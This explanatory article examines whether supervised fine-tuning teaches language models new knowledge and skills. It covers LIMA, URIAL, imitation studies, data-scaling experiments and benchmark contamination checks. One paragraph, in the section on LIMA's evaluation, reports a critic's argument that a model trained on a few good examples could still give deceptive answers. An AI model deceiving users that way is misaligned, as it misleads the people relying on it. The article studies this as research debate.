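# Whether supervised fine-tuning can teach language models new knowledge and skills

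## What supervised fine-tuning does and what is in dispute

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a training stage in which developers take a large language model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on prompts paired with desired answers. They use it to turn the model into an assistant that responds usefully to questions and instructions, or to fit it to a narrower task such as translation or solving mathematical problems. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how much a model learns in this stage. Some hold that fine-tuning only brings out, in a better format, what the model had already learned from its earlier training. Others hold that it adds skills and knowledge, and a third group holds that the result depends on what the model could do beforehand.

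### The two stages and their common objective

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other documents, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The resulting model is called the base model. It has learned a great deal from this text, but it continues documents rather than answering people. After the line "What is the capital of France?" a base model may write "Paris", or it may write four more quiz questions, because both continuations occur on the web.

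Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers written by people or another model, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for the good ones.

Take a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) is one of many papers that write out the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible.For a single pair it is

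$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct answer token, given the prompt and the answer so far. Training averages this sum over all pairs. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so most of the pressure falls on tokens that the model did not expect.

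The pretraining loss for a document with tokens $z_1, \ldots, z_N$ has the same form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(z_n \mid z_{<n})$$

The pretraining loss on a prompt and answer joined into one document equals the fine-tuning loss plus terms for the prompt tokens, which supervised fine-tuning usually drops. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) writes this as a mask that multiplies the loss by 1 for each answer token and 0 for each prompt token. This trains the model to answer prompts without training it to predict which prompts people will send. Continued pretraining, a related method, keeps the full loss and uses plain documents instead of prompts and answers.

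Suppose a training example pairs a question about where an obscure chemist was born with the answer "Tartu". If the base model has never seen this fact, it will give "Tartu" a low probability, so the loss will be high and the update will raise that probability. The loss would be just as high if the model had seen the fact many times but tended to follow such questions with another question. The update teaches a fact in the first case and changes a habit of response in the second, but the loss is calculated the same way in both. The model learned all its facts in pretraining through this same loss, so the objective doesn't prevent fine-tuning from adding more. Only experiments can show how much it adds in practice, and with what side effects.

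### How much data each stage uses

The two stages differ most in scale, and a few developers publish enough detail to measure the difference. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, released with the data from every stage. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a similar sequence for a smaller model with three billion parameters.

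| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens in the SFT stage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct (short, direct answers) | up to 5.9 trillion | 3.4 billion | about 1,700 to 1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think (long reasoning before the answer) | up to 5.9 trillion | 45.4 billion | about 130 to 1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 11.2 trillion | about 8 billion (1.8 billion, repeated four times) | about 1,400 to 1 |

Even these ratios somewhat overstate fine-tuning's share of training. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the report on a later model from the same family, includes masked prompt tokens in its totals and bases its own figure on Olmo 3's 45.4 billion. The number of tokens that contribute to the loss is therefore smaller.

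Fine-tuning may teach a model a lot even with comparatively few tokens, because a new fact takes only a sentence to state and fine-tuning data are far more concentrated than web text. The set for Olmo 3 7B Think holds about 2.27 million examples, roughly seven in ten of them from its mathematics, science and programming categories. Many examples repeat a prompt with a different solution, and stronger models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote much of the reasoning. A model trained on this set sees more worked solutions of one kind than it would in a far longer run over ordinary web pages.

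Recent practice has also made the stages harder to separate. Both developers insert a shorter stage, which they call midtraining, before supervised fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces (written-out intermediate steps) in their 100 billion tokens of midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. Hugging Face added instruction and reasoning data in the last part of pretraining, then trained the model for four passes over 35 billion tokens of reasoning traces before fine-tuning. A base model from 2025 may therefore have already seen a lot of data that resembles fine-tuning data. When such a model needs only a little fine-tuning to reason well, it may have learned to reason from those earlier examples rather than from plain web text. Whether the skill "came from pretraining" then depends partly on which stages one counts as pretraining.

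### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, gave the dispute its name and usual wording. Its superficial alignment hypothesis holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (the paper's word for the later tuning) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

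A subdistribution is one of the many kinds of text that a base model has learned to imitate, such as manuals, forum arguments, exam papers and fiction. Patient, well-organised answers to questions are another. According to the hypothesis, fine-tuning makes the model consistently write this kind of text, but what it can say in those answers comes from pretraining.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) splits the hypothesis into three claims to test: the model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, post-training is largely about style and teaches the model no new capabilities, and a small number of examples is enough to bring the model to its best performance on a task.

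Raghavendra and colleagues state the hypothesis more strongly than Zhou and colleagues do, in two ways. They write "entirely" where the original has "almost entirely", so a single newly learned fact would refute their version. They also claim that a few examples exhaust all possible improvement, whereas Zhou and colleagues claim only, as a corollary, that a rather small set could "sufficiently tune" a model. Steady gains from the thousandth to the ten-thousandth example would contradict the stronger claim but may be consistent with the weaker one.

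Some of these claims could also be true while others are false. A model might learn a new procedure from ten thousand worked examples that mention only familiar facts, in which case the claim about capability would be false but the claim about knowledge would still hold. Or it might already have a capability but need a very large number of examples to use it reliably, in which case only the claim about quantity would be false. A few dozen examples might also be enough to teach a model one new fact, so success with little data doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. This matters for interpreting the early evidence, because the hypothesis predicts that small data sets will work, but they could also work for other reasons.

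Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) say in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge" and "capabilities", so supporters and critics of the hypothesis were often arguing about different things. They find that supporters make three separate points: that a model can be adapted with few training examples, by changing few parameters, or without changing its weights at all. The last two rely on techniques that recur throughout the literature.

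LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) is the standard way to fine-tune a model with few trainable parameters. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. For a weight matrix with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, LoRA learns an addition of the form $BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. This reduces the number of trainable parameters from $d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}}$ to $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$. With both dimensions at 4,096 and $r = 8$, the count falls from 16.8 million to about 65,500, or 0.4%. One argument is that if such a small addition makes a model good at a task, the model must already have had most of what the task requires. This argument has some force, but 65,500 parameters stored at 16 bits each take up about a million bits for one matrix, and a large model has hundreds of matrices, so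 there is still room for a fair number of new facts.

In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt before a new question, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. If a base model can solve a problem this way, it is hard to argue that fine-tuning on similar problems gave it the ability. Fine-tuning would then count as elicitation, which means making a model more likely to do what it could already do. Failure under few-shot prompting is weaker evidence about what the model can do, because a different prompt might have worked.

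### Facts and skills

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if we separate learning facts from learning skills. A fact here means an arbitrary association, such as the link between a person and their place of birth. Nobody can work it out from other knowledge, and learning one such fact doesn't help with learning the next. For example, Raghavendra and colleagues used news events from after March 2023, when the pretraining data of their model, Llama 3 8B, ended. One question asks which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), which the model could guess but not derive from its pretraining data.

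A skill is a procedure that works on cases the learner has not seen. The usual example is solving the problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. A typical problem might be to work out how many rolls a baker has left after filling four trays with twelve rolls each and selling thirty. The model has to multiply, subtract and report 18. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems and a separate set of test problems, and memorising the answer to the baker's problem does not help with a test problem about train tickets. If accuracy on the test problems rises after fine-tuning, the model has either learned a general procedure or become better at using one it already had.

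Some tasks require both knowledge and skill. Raghavendra and colleagues also asked who the father of that most-streamed artist is. To answer "Billy Ray Cyrus", a model must recall the event and then reason one step further, so it can fail because it lacks either the fact or the procedure.

The main test of factual knowledge is closed-book question answering, in which the model answers with no documents supplied. A higher score does not by itself show that the model has learned new facts. Before teaching their model any of the new events, Raghavendra and colleagues compared the base model with a version fine-tuned on multi-step questions. The base model answered 8 of the 100 direct questions correctly and the fine-tuned version answered 32. The fine-tuning data contained nothing from after the cutoff, and so none of the relevant facts, which means the gain must have come from better use of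 what the model already held, or from better guessing. To show that fine-tuning has taught a fact, researchers therefore have to establish first that the base model did not know it, which usually means asking repeatedly and in varied ways.

Closed-book tests can also reveal whether fine-tuning has made a model less reliable about old facts, which can happen even when it successfully learns new ones. Such errors are often called hallucinations, a loose term for fluent but false output. In research on teaching facts, the term means a wrong factual answer, especially to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

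### What would tell the positions apart

If fine-tuning mostly elicits abilities the base model already has, performance should level off after a modest number of examples, once the model has learned the format. The base model should also produce some correct solutions if given enough attempts, and it should be hard to add facts that were missing from pretraining. Those who believe that fine-tuning teaches new knowledge and skills expect accuracy on unseen problems to keep rising with more examples, well after the model has learned the format. They also expect the model to be able to recall and use facts that it demonstrably lacked before fine-tuning.

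If the third position is right, the same set of examples should transform one base model and do little for another. This is hard to test because base models differ in size, in pretraining data and, since midtraining became common, in how much instruction and reasoning data they have already been trained on. Most developers do not disclose that amount.

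## The case that fine-tuning mostly brings out what pretraining taught

Most of the evidence for this view dates from 2023, when researchers began turning Meta's LLaMA base models into chatbots. Zhou and colleagues built one such chatbot to test their superficial alignment hypothesis.

### A chatbot from a thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, and called the result LIMA. Four hundred examples came from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 answers themselves.

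They wanted varied prompts and answers that sounded alike. They took high-scoring questions on many subjects from Stack Exchange and kept only answers that had a reader score of at least 10 and were between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long. They dropped answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers, because an assistant would not write that way. In the answers they wrote themselves, they kept to one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it.

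Crowd workers then compared answers from LIMA and other systems on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer, or found neither significantly better, in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also preferred LIMA to Alpaca 65B, a version of the same base model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

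The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative about fine-tuning, because the other systems had different base models. But Alpaca's examples also differed in quality, since another language model had written them. To separate the effects of quantity and quality, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller 7B model on several data sets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Training on varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than training on the same number of wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all how-to questions. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold did not improve the grade.

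LIMA's results on conversation are harder to explain without the hypothesis. Each of the 1,000 training examples had only one exchange, and in six of ten test conversations the model failed to follow the prompt within three turns. The researchers then added 30 longer dialogues and trained the base model again. The share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The sample is small, but 30 dialogues are unlikely to have taught a model how conversation works. More likely, it learned this from the many conversations in its pretraining data, and the added dialogues trained it to apply that knowledge when responding to users.

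### Which tokens change

A comparison of answers shows that a little training changes a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show what exactly has changed. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked at this token by token. They gave a question $q$ to a tuned model and let it write an answer $o_1, o_2, \ldots$, taking its most probable token each time. At every position $t$ they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and noted how highly it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen:

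$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ in } P_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$$

A position is unshifted if $\eta_t = 1$, marginal if $\eta_t$ is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is higher. At a shifted position, the base model would rarely have chosen that token.

For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. Two other pairs of 7B models, whose tuned versions had only supervised fine-tuning, gave similar results. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Here", "Thank", "sorry" and "Remember", which open an answer, connect its parts or introduce a refusal or a warning. Factual words were mostly unshifted. In one answer, the base model would also have chosen "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's weight and length. Given only the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write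 a fluent answer. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

However, this method tests the base model only one token at a time, given everything the tuned model has written so far, and a good start makes the rest easier to predict. Suppose a tuned model sets up the right equation for a maths problem where the base model would have set up a wrong one. Both models would then predict the same tokens for the routine arithmetic that follows, so only a few tokens would shift, but those few would decide whether the answer was right. A low share of shifted tokens therefore cannot show that the change was unimportant.

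*ADEPT* (2025) later applied the same kind of analysis to a model after continued pretraining for medicine and found that the shifted tokens were concentrated in medical terms. The method can therefore detect changes in content, which makes it more informative that Lin and colleagues found few such changes after chat tuning. Their finding may still be specific to the data that developers use to train chat assistants.

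*Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined reasoning in models after reinforcement learning and again found that few positions changed, but its results are a reason not to judge a change by the word involved. The base and tuned models nearly agreed at most occurrences of "the", yet it was one of the most frequent words at the positions where they diverged strongly. Similarly, "However" could be a matter of style in a chat answer but mark where a model corrects a mistake in a proof.

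*The Imitation Game* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' method to mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, after supervised fine-tuning and after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. It concludes that GRPO selectively changed the parts most relevant to mathematical and procedural reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base models and chat models is stylistic, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier findings suggest.

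### An assistant without any fine-tuning

If chat tuning mainly teaches style, a prompt should be able to supply that style instead. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt and put it before every question, leaving the base model's weights unchanged. The prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three examples of its answers, which are polite and well organised, often with numbered points and a short summary at the end.

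They tested the method, which they named URIAL, on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful requests on safety. The table gives the average grades.

| Base model | Question in a plain template | Fixed prompt with three examples | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
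| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, the prompt did better than the developers' own tuning, which was supervised fine-tuning for Mistral and included reinforcement learning for Llama 2. Much of this advantage came from style, since Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18 when the examples in the prompt had plain, basic answers. Its factuality grade rose from 3.14 with the plain template to 4.16 with the full prompt. Any real gain in accuracy must have come from the three examples or from knowledge already in the weights.

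Lin and colleagues say that programming, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning rather than prompts alone. The open models they tested were weak at programming and mathematics, with or without tuning.

Results from newer base models give this view some support. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that as little as 151 kilobytes of added information could bring SmolLM3 or Olmo 3 to strong performance on some tasks. Both models had already been trained on some instruction data, however, which may account for part of this.

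### Better style without better accuracy

The grades in these studies could be misleading if the graders responded to style. Lin and colleagues report that people agreed with the GPT-based judgments in 87.8% of comparisons, but this agreement is reassuring only if people can tell a correct answer from one that merely sounds correct.

When *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues) came out in 2023, many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply. Gudibande and colleagues tested this approach by fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the paper found that fine-tuning often failed to copy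 ChatGPT's abilities.

On three standard tests, however, the fine-tuned models scored no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. The tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects; HumanEval, a set of programming problems; and Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. Scores improved when the base model was larger, but not when more conversations were added.

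The models had learned to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA base model also did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model compared two machine-learning methods as confidently as ChatGPT and in the same format, but its explanation was completely wrong.

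Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a modest amount of fine-tuning trains a model to extract knowledge it already has and adds little new knowledge. They also fine-tuned models on a narrower dataset of 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions. The 7B base model scored 17% on Natural Questions itself, compared with 10% after training on the broad conversations and 22% after training on the short questions. The 13B model scored 20%, 15% and 27% under the same three conditions, and ChatGPT scored 31%.

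These gains are compatible with the elicitation view but don't establish it. A set of 6,000 questions covers only a tiny part of Wikipedia, so fine-tuning probably taught the model mostly to give short answers using facts from pretraining. It may also have taught the model some facts that happened to appear in the test. The drop after training on conversations is ambiguous too. The test accepts only an exact match with a reference answer, so a model that gives longer answers could lose points without forgetting anything.

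### Whether preference was the right test for LIMA

An early critique of LIMA, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, appeared in June 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety. It objected that Zhou and colleagues had judged their model almost entirely by preference comparisons and reported no standard benchmarks. Such comparisons don't show whether a model can pass a medical exam or write Python code that meets a specification.

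The critic also disliked that the headline figures combined wins with ties. The table separates them, using the shares in the post, and adds the critic's estimate of how often LIMA would win if workers always had to choose. The estimate assumes that the strength of workers' preferences follows a normal distribution.

| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | Other system better | Estimated LIMA wins without ties |
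|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

Workers preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's about three times as often as the reverse, so LIMA's result is less impressive than "equivalent or better in 43% of cases" suggests. We can't tell from these figures whether GPT-4's advantage came from its pretraining or its later training.

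Some readers defended LIMA's omission of standard benchmark scores. One thought that human evaluation was generally better than most benchmarks, whose questions can be badly designed or leak into the training data, and that competing at all with the best available model was an achievement. The best reply was that MMLU and similar tests measure capabilities, which the usual kinds of alignment training were not improving, so the missing scores would have told readers little.

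The results of Gudibande and colleagues support this second reply, because their models' benchmark scores stayed flat. But the results weaken the first reply, because human raters had given high marks to models that were no more accurate than before. Raghavendra and colleagues later saw the same problem with an AI judge, which preferred a LIMA-tuned model's answers to maths problems even though many were wrong.

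Benchmarks would have helped test the hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly brings out what pretraining taught, since a rise in scores too large to come from format alone would have counted against it. A preference test can show that 1,000 examples are enough to make a pleasing chatbot, but not whether the model has learned anything new.

In *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, the critic also argued that a few good examples can't stop a model from sometimes giving harmful or deceptive answers, because a model that imitates a deceptive writer could behave just as well on those examples. A commenter replied that the hypothesis doesn't imply that bad answers will be eliminated. The critic responded that its testable part is the corollary that a small set of examples can "sufficiently tune" a model, but conceded that Zhou and colleagues never define "sufficiently". LIMA, with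 13 safety examples in its training data, responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, which could count as sufficient or not depending on the standard used.

### From "a few are enough" to "more add nothing"

Even if 1,000 examples are enough for a good chatbot, another 100,000 might still teach it something. LIMA's main evidence against this is an experiment in which sixteen times as much data brought no improvement. That experiment used a 7B model and examples from a single source, and graded the answers for helpfulness. A model could reach its best helpfulness grade once it had learned to write clear, complete answers, and still have a lot to learn about solving equations.

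Zhou and colleagues are more careful about the quantity of data than many summaries of their work. They found that more data stopped helping when the prompts did not also become more diverse, and they suggest that the benefit of more data depends on its diversity and quality. They acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. More examples might make good answers more reliable even if they taught the model no new facts or skills.

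Gudibande and colleagues come closer to testing whether more data adds capability, because they increased the amount of training data and measured accuracy. But their training conversations covered many subjects, and only a small share would have helped with any one benchmark. A stricter test would train a single base model on increasing numbers of worked examples of one skill and count how many new problems it solves.

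## The case that fine-tuning teaches skills and improves with more data

Raghavendra and colleagues ran this kind of test on several base models and tasks in 2024. Accuracy kept rising as they added data, and they concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough, but weaker evidence that the models learned new skills, mainly because the base models could already solve many of the test problems when given a few solved examples in the prompt.

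### How accuracy grew with the number of examples

The researchers used Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Mistral 7B. They avoided the chat versions, whose developers had probably already tuned them on similar tasks. For each task they trained separate copies of a model on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or up to as many as the data set contained, and also tested the base model without fine-tuning. They trained each copy on its examples three times, updating all the weights instead of only a small set of added ones, as LoRA does. Because of the cost, they made fewer runs with the 70B models.

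The mathematics examples came from a version of GSM8K whose solutions split each problem into smaller questions and answer them in turn. For multi-step questions, the researchers built 2,700 examples from a data set called SubQA. To answer one of them, the model must identify Shirley Temple as the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, then name the government post she held. For programming, they trained on up to 10,000 examples and tested on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval that checks each program more thoroughly.

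For instruction following, they tested on IFEval, a set of about 500 instructions that software can check, such as a request for more than 400 words. They compared training on Conifer, whose prompts contain many detailed constraints, as IFEval's do, with training on Dolly, whose prompts are ordinary requests, such as how to start running.

They then fitted a curve to the results for each model and task:

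$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is accuracy in per cent, $D$ is the number of training examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. In this power law, doubling the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor each time, $2^{1/b}$. A larger $b$ means a flatter curve.

For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66, so each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.095. On this curve, going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples raises accuracy from 48.0% to 52.5%, and the full 7,500 examples bring it to 62.4%. The table gives the relative gain from doubling the data for the three smallest models, calculated from the published values of $b$.

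| Training examples | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.5% | 15.0% | 13.5% |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 9.3% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Programming | 3.0% | 4.0% | 10.2% |
| Instruction following (Conifer) | 6.0% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Instruction following (Dolly) | 3.3% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

These gains are relative, so a large one can still be small in percentage points. Doubling the data from 1,000 to 2,000 examples improves Llama 2 7B's mathematics score by 13.5%, but only from 14.9% to 16.9%.

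Llama 3 8B gained little from more programming examples. Its curve rises from 33.0% accuracy at 100 examples to 40.2% at 10,000, which is close to the plateau that the elicitation view predicts. The content of the examples also mattered. The same model's fitted IFEval score is 63.5% with 5,000 Conifer examples, compared with 46.3% with 5,000 from Dolly.

Zhou and colleagues found no benefit from sixteen times as much data, but they graded helpfulness rather than accuracy. The steady gains on mathematics contradict the strong claim that a small number of examples brings a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis can't be tested without a target score, because the last few points on a task may require far more information than the rest.

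### A thousand chat examples against a thousand maths problems

Raghavendra and colleagues compared general chat tuning with training on a task by fine-tuning one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K maths problems. The LIMA-tuned copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K-tuned copy solved 46.5%.

They also had GPT-4o compare both sets of answers, using the judging instructions from the original LIMA study. It chose the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84.4% of the time, the maths-tuned model's 0.24% of the time, and neither 14.2% of the time. GSM8K's notation may have contributed to this result. The maths-tuned model learned to write short questions and answers separated by asterisks, with the final number after a row of hash signs, and a judge looking for a good chat answer might well mark that down.

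On the multi-step questions, accuracy was 21% after fine-tuning on LIMA's data and 36% after fine-tuning on 1,000 SubQA examples. This time the judge favoured the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%. Preference and accuracy therefore sometimes agree, but a researcher who saw only the preferences couldn't tell when they did.

The gap in accuracy shows that 1,000 examples chosen for chat prepare a model poorly for maths tests. But the LIMA-tuned model may have had much the same mathematical ability as the maths-tuned model and failed to use it, so the gap doesn't yet show that the maths-tuned model learned mathematics from its examples.

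### Which mistakes disappeared

Raghavendra and colleagues next examined what the extra examples improved. They collected the wrong answers that Llama 3 8B and 70B gave before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. GPT-4o then checked each one for formatting errors, reasoning errors and, in mathematics, arithmetic errors. It checked for each type separately, so one answer could have more than one type of error.

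Format errors dropped within the first 100 examples and then levelled off, as expected under the hypothesis, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more data. The later gains in accuracy therefore came from something other than learning the layout of an answer.

The researchers also used $r^2$, which is 1 when a straight line fits the points perfectly, to measure how closely each kind of error followed the total number of wrong answers. For Llama 3 8B in mathematics, $r^2$ was 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for format errors. On multi-step questions, it was 0.99 for reasoning errors and 0.83 for format errors. The researchers take this difference as a sign that reasoning drives performance.

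These correlations are very weak evidence because each is calculated from only four points, one for each level of training data. A wrong answer to a maths word problem also usually contains a faulty step, so the number of reasoning errors would closely follow the number of wrong answers whatever fine-tuning had done. Even format errors, which hardly changed after the first 100 examples, had a correlation of 0.93, presumably because format errors and wrong answers both fell so much at the start.

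A fall in reasoning errors also doesn't show whether a model learned the reasoning during fine-tuning or could already do it. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem in three attempts out of ten, and fine-tuning raises that to eight. Its reasoning errors will fall sharply, even though it could already do the reasoning. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models may improve their reasoning or may learn to apply it effectively.

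*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) treats as superficial whatever a base model can achieve when training adjusts only its output layer, the final step that turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. These adjustments accounted for a significant portion of alignment, particularly in safety and detoxification, but tasks that involved reasoning needed deeper changes.

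Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to this definition because a base model could already contain most of what a task requires in a form that the output layer can't use by itself. They see no reason to call that knowledge new. When they applied the method to Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, it neither kept the added information small nor gave high accuracy, and other ways of adapting the model did much better. The failure of output-layer training on reasoning tasks may therefore be due more to the method than to what the base model lacked.

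### Whether the test problems had leaked

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its test problems may be in pretraining data. If so, fine-tuning on the training problems might raise accuracy by helping a model recall memorised solutions to the test problems, without improving its reasoning. To check this, Raghavendra and colleagues also tested their maths-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on GSM1k, an unpublished set of comparable problems, and reported a similar trend.

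*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from a language model. The researchers selected them to match GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick out one GSM1k problem mixed with four from GSM8K succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance.

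Other evidence suggests that leaked problems had little effect on this model. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the Llama 3 8B base model scored 54.7% on GSM8K and 53.4% on GSM1k. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account of the Llama 3 family, flags 41% of GSM8K as overlapping with the pretraining data but estimates that the overlap did not raise the 8B model's score.

GSM1k can rule out memorised answers, but it can't show when a model learned the skill. The web contains many worked arithmetic problems that belong to no benchmark, and a model that had learned the general method from those would solve new problems just as well as old ones.

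### What the fitted curve leaves open

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a power law can't hold indefinitely. The mathematics curve for Llama 3 8B would reach 100% at about 278,000 examples. The formula also gives 0% at zero examples, although base models usually solve some problems without fine-tuning.

Other formulas might fit the measured data equally well. When $b$ is large, $D^{1/b}$ behaves much like a logarithm, with which each doubling of the data would add a constant number of percentage points instead of multiplying the score by a constant factor. Each curve has at most six data sizes, too few to distinguish the two formulas with confidence. The choice of formula has little effect on the claim that accuracy was still rising at several thousand examples, but it greatly affects any prediction for a million.

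A model updates its weights once per batch, a small group of examples. Models trained on larger data sets received more updates, even though Raghavendra and colleagues used larger batches for them. For the smaller models, three passes over 100 examples in batches of 2 come to 150 updates, and three passes over 7,500 examples in batches of 16 come to about 1,400, more than nine times as many.

The effect could be larger for the 70B models, which had batches of 16 at the smallest data size. With 100 examples, they received only about 19 updates and may not have trained long enough to benefit fully from those examples. The researchers found that batch size had a big effect on small data sets. To isolate the value of new examples, they would have had to repeat the smaller sets until the number of updates matched those for the larger sets.

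### What the base models could do with a prompt

Raghavendra and colleagues tested every model without solved examples in the prompt, so that any gain would come from fine-tuning. This understates the base models' ability, so their scores with solved examples are a fairer baseline.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same six base models with solved examples in the prompt. The table compares points on Raghavendra and colleagues' curves with the scores from a version of the prompt whose examples did not come from GSM8K.

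| Base model | Solved examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on 1,000 problems (fitted) | Fine-tuned on 7,500 problems (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 14.9% | 21.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.1% | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.2% | 60.9% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.1% | 32.7% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.7% | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.5% | 68.7% | 85.8% |

With 1,000 training examples, fine-tuning did no better than prompting for most of these models, and clearly worse for Mistral and both sizes of Llama 3. Llama 3 8B scored 46.5%, about eight points below its score with a prompt. Based on the fitted curves, Llama 3 8B needs about 2,700 examples to match the prompt, and Mistral needs about 4,000.

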